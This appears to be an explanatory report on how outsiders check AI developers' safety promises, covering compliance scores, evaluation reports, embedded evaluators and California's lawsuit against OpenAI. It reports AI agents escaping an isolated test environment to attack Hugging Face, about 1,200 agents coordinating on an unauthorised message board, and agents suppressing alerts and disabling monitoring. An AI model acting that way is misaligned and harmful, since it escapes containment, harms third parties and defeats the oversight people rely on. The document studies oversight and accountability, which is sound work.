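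Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, made the accusation more specific. He said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI, but "in private" drive the race and boast to prospective investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. Anthropic had described to investors a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, but it did so in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

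The two messages are also compatible, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. The filing is probably the more reliable guide to what Anthropic plans to do, because investors can sue if it is misleading. It supports the claim that the company is racing, which Anthropic already concedes in its argument about competitors.

The charge of hypocrisy is strongest if Anthropic's warnings imply that nobody should build such systems. Anthropic denies this implication because it believes that others will build them anyway and that a careful developer should be among the leaders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't credibly present itself as safe while it weakens its earlier commitments. His objection is harder to answer because it relies only on what Anthropic promised and later withdrew.

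Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment, and the protest did not prevent the largest initial public offering on record. Twelve days later, Amodei addressed the main accusation in his essay on the training delay, writing that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". To hold Anthropic to that promise, outsiders would have to know what its leaders believe, whereas under the old policy they could have compared such a promise with a list of capabilities and the safeguards each one required.

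## Checking AI developers' assurances against what they did

Outsiders can check some of what AI developers do, though not what Anthropic's chief executive believes. They can score companies against their public promises, investigate incidents, place evaluators inside companies, or obtain internal records through a lawsuit. With published documents alone, they can answer few of the six questions that help test a stated reason, because a company chooses what to publish and usually keeps its internal records private.

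### Scores for keeping promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored what all 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour, using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only 53%.

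Scores varied widely between promises, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. Companies averaged 71% for sharing safety research, 62% for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), 34.4% for helping outsiders find and report flaws, and 17% for protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting weights, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

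A company keeps a promise to share research by publishing it, so the public record is nearly all the evidence anyone needs. The public record is weaker evidence of security. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, because a description could help thieves. That company would score zero, while one that published an excellent security policy and ignored it could score highly. The 17% therefore shows that most companies gave the public no way to check their promise on security, but it doesn't show that most of them broke it.

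The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. For its summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, the results of standard model tests, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, with 37 indicators in total, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

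Some of these indicators concern conduct. Reviewers marked Meta down, for instance, for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company, although its written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable. Others concern publication or goodwill. Companies gained credit for publishing the standing instructions they give their models, answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Each of the three leading companies received its best grade for sharing information and its worst for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

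The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel had disputed OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. These facts do not make the grades wrong, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

The institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. Less than six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. The grade reflected how much OpenAI tested its models, and reviewers had little chance of discovering from public documents that the tests themselves were dangerous. They had, however, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely.

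### When test results do not support the conclusion

A company may publish its test results without showing that the results support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued this in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 matched or outperformed human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not explained how the scores supported that conclusion, or what scores would have led to a different one. He made similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

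A developer that concludes from a test score that its model is safe needs a rule for which scores would indicate danger. If it never states the rule, readers cannot tell whether any result would have led it to hold the model back. A developer can fairly reply that answering exam questions about viruses is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. But if it discounts a high score for that reason, a low score on the same test should not be very reassuring either, unless the developer explains why the model would need to pass the test before it could do harm.

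Outside testers often have to rely on the company too. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks depended on assurances from OpenAI. The company confirmed, for example, that it had shared any tools known to improve the model's performance drastically and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR listed these assurances, so readers could at least see which parts of the evaluation depended on them. For a later evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

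Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a safeguard that a government tester could not check. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5. It also said that testers it had recruited confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber attack on its safeguards that they had verified. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. That slightly understates the evidence, since the recruited testers were outsiders, but OpenAI chose them and reported their findings.

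### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it believed it had isolated from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

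OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) confirmed that the agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." The admission is serious, but it is also partly an excuse in Austin's sense, because it places much of the responsibility on the technology rather than on the people who set up the test.

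Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated separately. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised, although OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test scored the agents, rather than to steal the answers.

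Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out the limits of this investigation. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident. The magazine has a reason to be critical, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers reported these limits themselves.

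Incident investigators can examine records that outside scorers don't see, and can discover that the company's first account was wrong. But they can investigate only events that somebody noticed. OpenAI later told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A detailed report on one of these events cannot show how serious or typical the others were.

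### How a sincere policy drifts away from practice

OpenAI may have believed its assurances about testing when it gave them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains how a company can keep believing in a safety policy while its practice moves away from it. In the normalisation of deviance, people break a safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and they gradually come to regard the breach as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

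Engineers had seen damage to the seals in *Challenger*'s booster rockets on earlier flights, and the damage seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers and NASA overruled them. By then, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to delay. Vaughan concluded that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

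Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift:

- **Production pressure:** schedules and competition make safety checks look like obstacles.
- **False assurance from past success:** people take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- **Weaker independent oversight:** regulators come to cooperate with the company or rely on it to check itself.

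The second cause is easy to underestimate. If agents would escape from a test environment in one test out of 100, there is still about a 60% chance of running 50 tests without an escape. An engineer who initially thinks the environment is equally likely to be this leaky or completely secure should therefore raise her confidence that it is secure only from 50% to about 62% after 50 clean tests. She should be even less confident if the earlier tests used weaker models, or if an agent could have escaped without anyone noticing.

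In a company that drifts, staff may follow the written procedure throughout while changing their view of which warnings matter, whereas a company that adopts a policy for show never follows it. An auditor who checked only that somebody had reviewed every alert would miss the drift. To catch it, she would have to compare how staff handled the same kind of alert in January and in June.

Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. A study of failures also leaves out organisations that tolerated small breaches for years and then corrected them. Their argument that AI developers are drifting relies largely on public evidence, such as the resignations of safety researchers, so it gives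 a reason to examine a company's records but does not establish what they contain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. This access would address a weakness of earlier testing, in which evaluators usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to do the embedded evaluation itself, but its argument holds regardless, because evaluators cannot catch an escape that happens months before they arrive.

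OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. For three weeks from 21 July, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

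Anthropic was the first of the two to announce that it had begun to carry out the September promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The description of the access is Anthropic's own, and METR's assessments should provide a better test of it.

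OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI decides which employees the evaluators can question freely |
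| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the company's monitoring | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

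These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access, due to begin in early December, are not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of another safety research group, objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

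OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that OpenAI might well have met those commitments, but noted that it had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the narrow terms were only a first step.

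Some of the restrictions have good reasons. Developers fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, which explains why the researchers in the July pilot had to use OpenAI's devices and leave them on the premises. The rule on conversations is harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. But an employee who wants to report that her manager ignores alerts would reveal herself to the company.

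The terms on publication also determine how much readers can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers who know that something is missing can give the result less weight. Transluce's restriction on unreleased models matters more, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will depend on that committee to act on them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay protects users from attackers, but it also lets OpenAI announce each flaw together with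 its fix.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a promising way to compare a developer's words with its conduct. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims the developer has made. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. A single clear example would refute this, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because the evaluators can search only the records that OpenAI kept and let them see.

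### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the foundation that oversees it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it developed and tested models.

Bonta challenges OpenAI's assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used isolated test environments strong enough to contain them. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

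The state is suing under two broad laws rather than directly under SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law without any intent to deceive if it is likely to deceive the public, so OpenAI could lose this claim even if it sincerely believed its assurances. The other is public nuisance law, under which the state claims that OpenAI's testing harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

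Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total could be large because courts can count violations generously. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

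In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. If other careful developers have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable precautions, but it does not help show that its statements about them were accurate.

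No court has ruled on these allegations. "Strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's summary of OpenAI's assurances, so the strength of the case may depend heavily on the company's own wording. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but the 80 are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, not confirmed attacks on other companies.

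### What the lawsuit could reveal

During discovery, before a trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. California could use this process to learn what OpenAI's internal policies required, which alerts its monitoring produced before the attack, who read the alerts and what they decided.

Such records could distinguish between explanations that outsiders can't tell apart. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. An engineer's message reporting an escape, followed by an instruction to carry on, would suggest that managers knew their public assurances were false. A year of similar alerts that staff had learned to close as routine would look more like the drift described by Barkett and colleagues. If nobody received an alert, the monitoring was weaker than OpenAI claimed, though its managers may not have known.

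The state has already tried to get information without a trial. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn, and he alleges that the company answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In a lawsuit, a judge can examine that disagreement and order the company to produce more.

Legal discovery has exposed large gaps between what companies said publicly and what they knew. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, settled in 1998, brought out millions of pages of internal documents, many of which showed that companies had understood the dangers of smoking while publicly disputing them. OpenAI's internal records have also emerged in court. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a group of more than 50 organisations asked California Attorney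 General Rob Bonta to reconsider his agreement to OpenAI's restructuring because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The group already opposed OpenAI's plans, so its reading of that evidence needs checking against the documents.

A lawsuit may still reveal little to the public. OpenAI can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and ask the judge to seal trade secrets, and the parties could settle before anyone sees the important records. Discovery is also limited to the claims against one company, so it could show whether OpenAI's testing matched its assurances in 2026 without showing how Google or Anthropic tests its models.

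### Whether liability makes companies say less

OpenAI published some of the evidence Bonta is using. According to the Associated Press, he cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers will probably notice that such candid publications can be used in a complaint.

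The number of reported incidents can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 100 times in a year. One has good monitoring and detects 80 cases, while the other detects 10. If both report honestly, the developer with better monitoring seems eight times as dangerous, just as a government's human rights record can seem to worsen when monitors get better at finding abuse. A developer that fears a lawsuit could improve its apparent record by monitoring its agents less closely.

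Staying silent also has drawbacks, because customers and evaluators expect some explanation of how a company controls its models, and state officials can demand one. After the attack, a coalition of 15 states called for more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's lawsuit did not immediately stop OpenAI from giving assurances. Two days after the suit, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, on how it contains models during research and monitors them closely during internal use. OpenAI may have prepared that document before the suit, so later versions will be better evidence of the suit's effect.

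The public would lose little if liability led companies to stop calling their safeguards "robust" without evidence, but much more if it led them to stop recording and reporting failures. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system modelled on American aviation's, in which people report safety problems anonymously and investigators look for causes instead of assigning blame. If a developer promptly reported an escaped agent, a law could prevent that report from being used against it, but still hold the developer liable if it had told the public that its agents could not escape.
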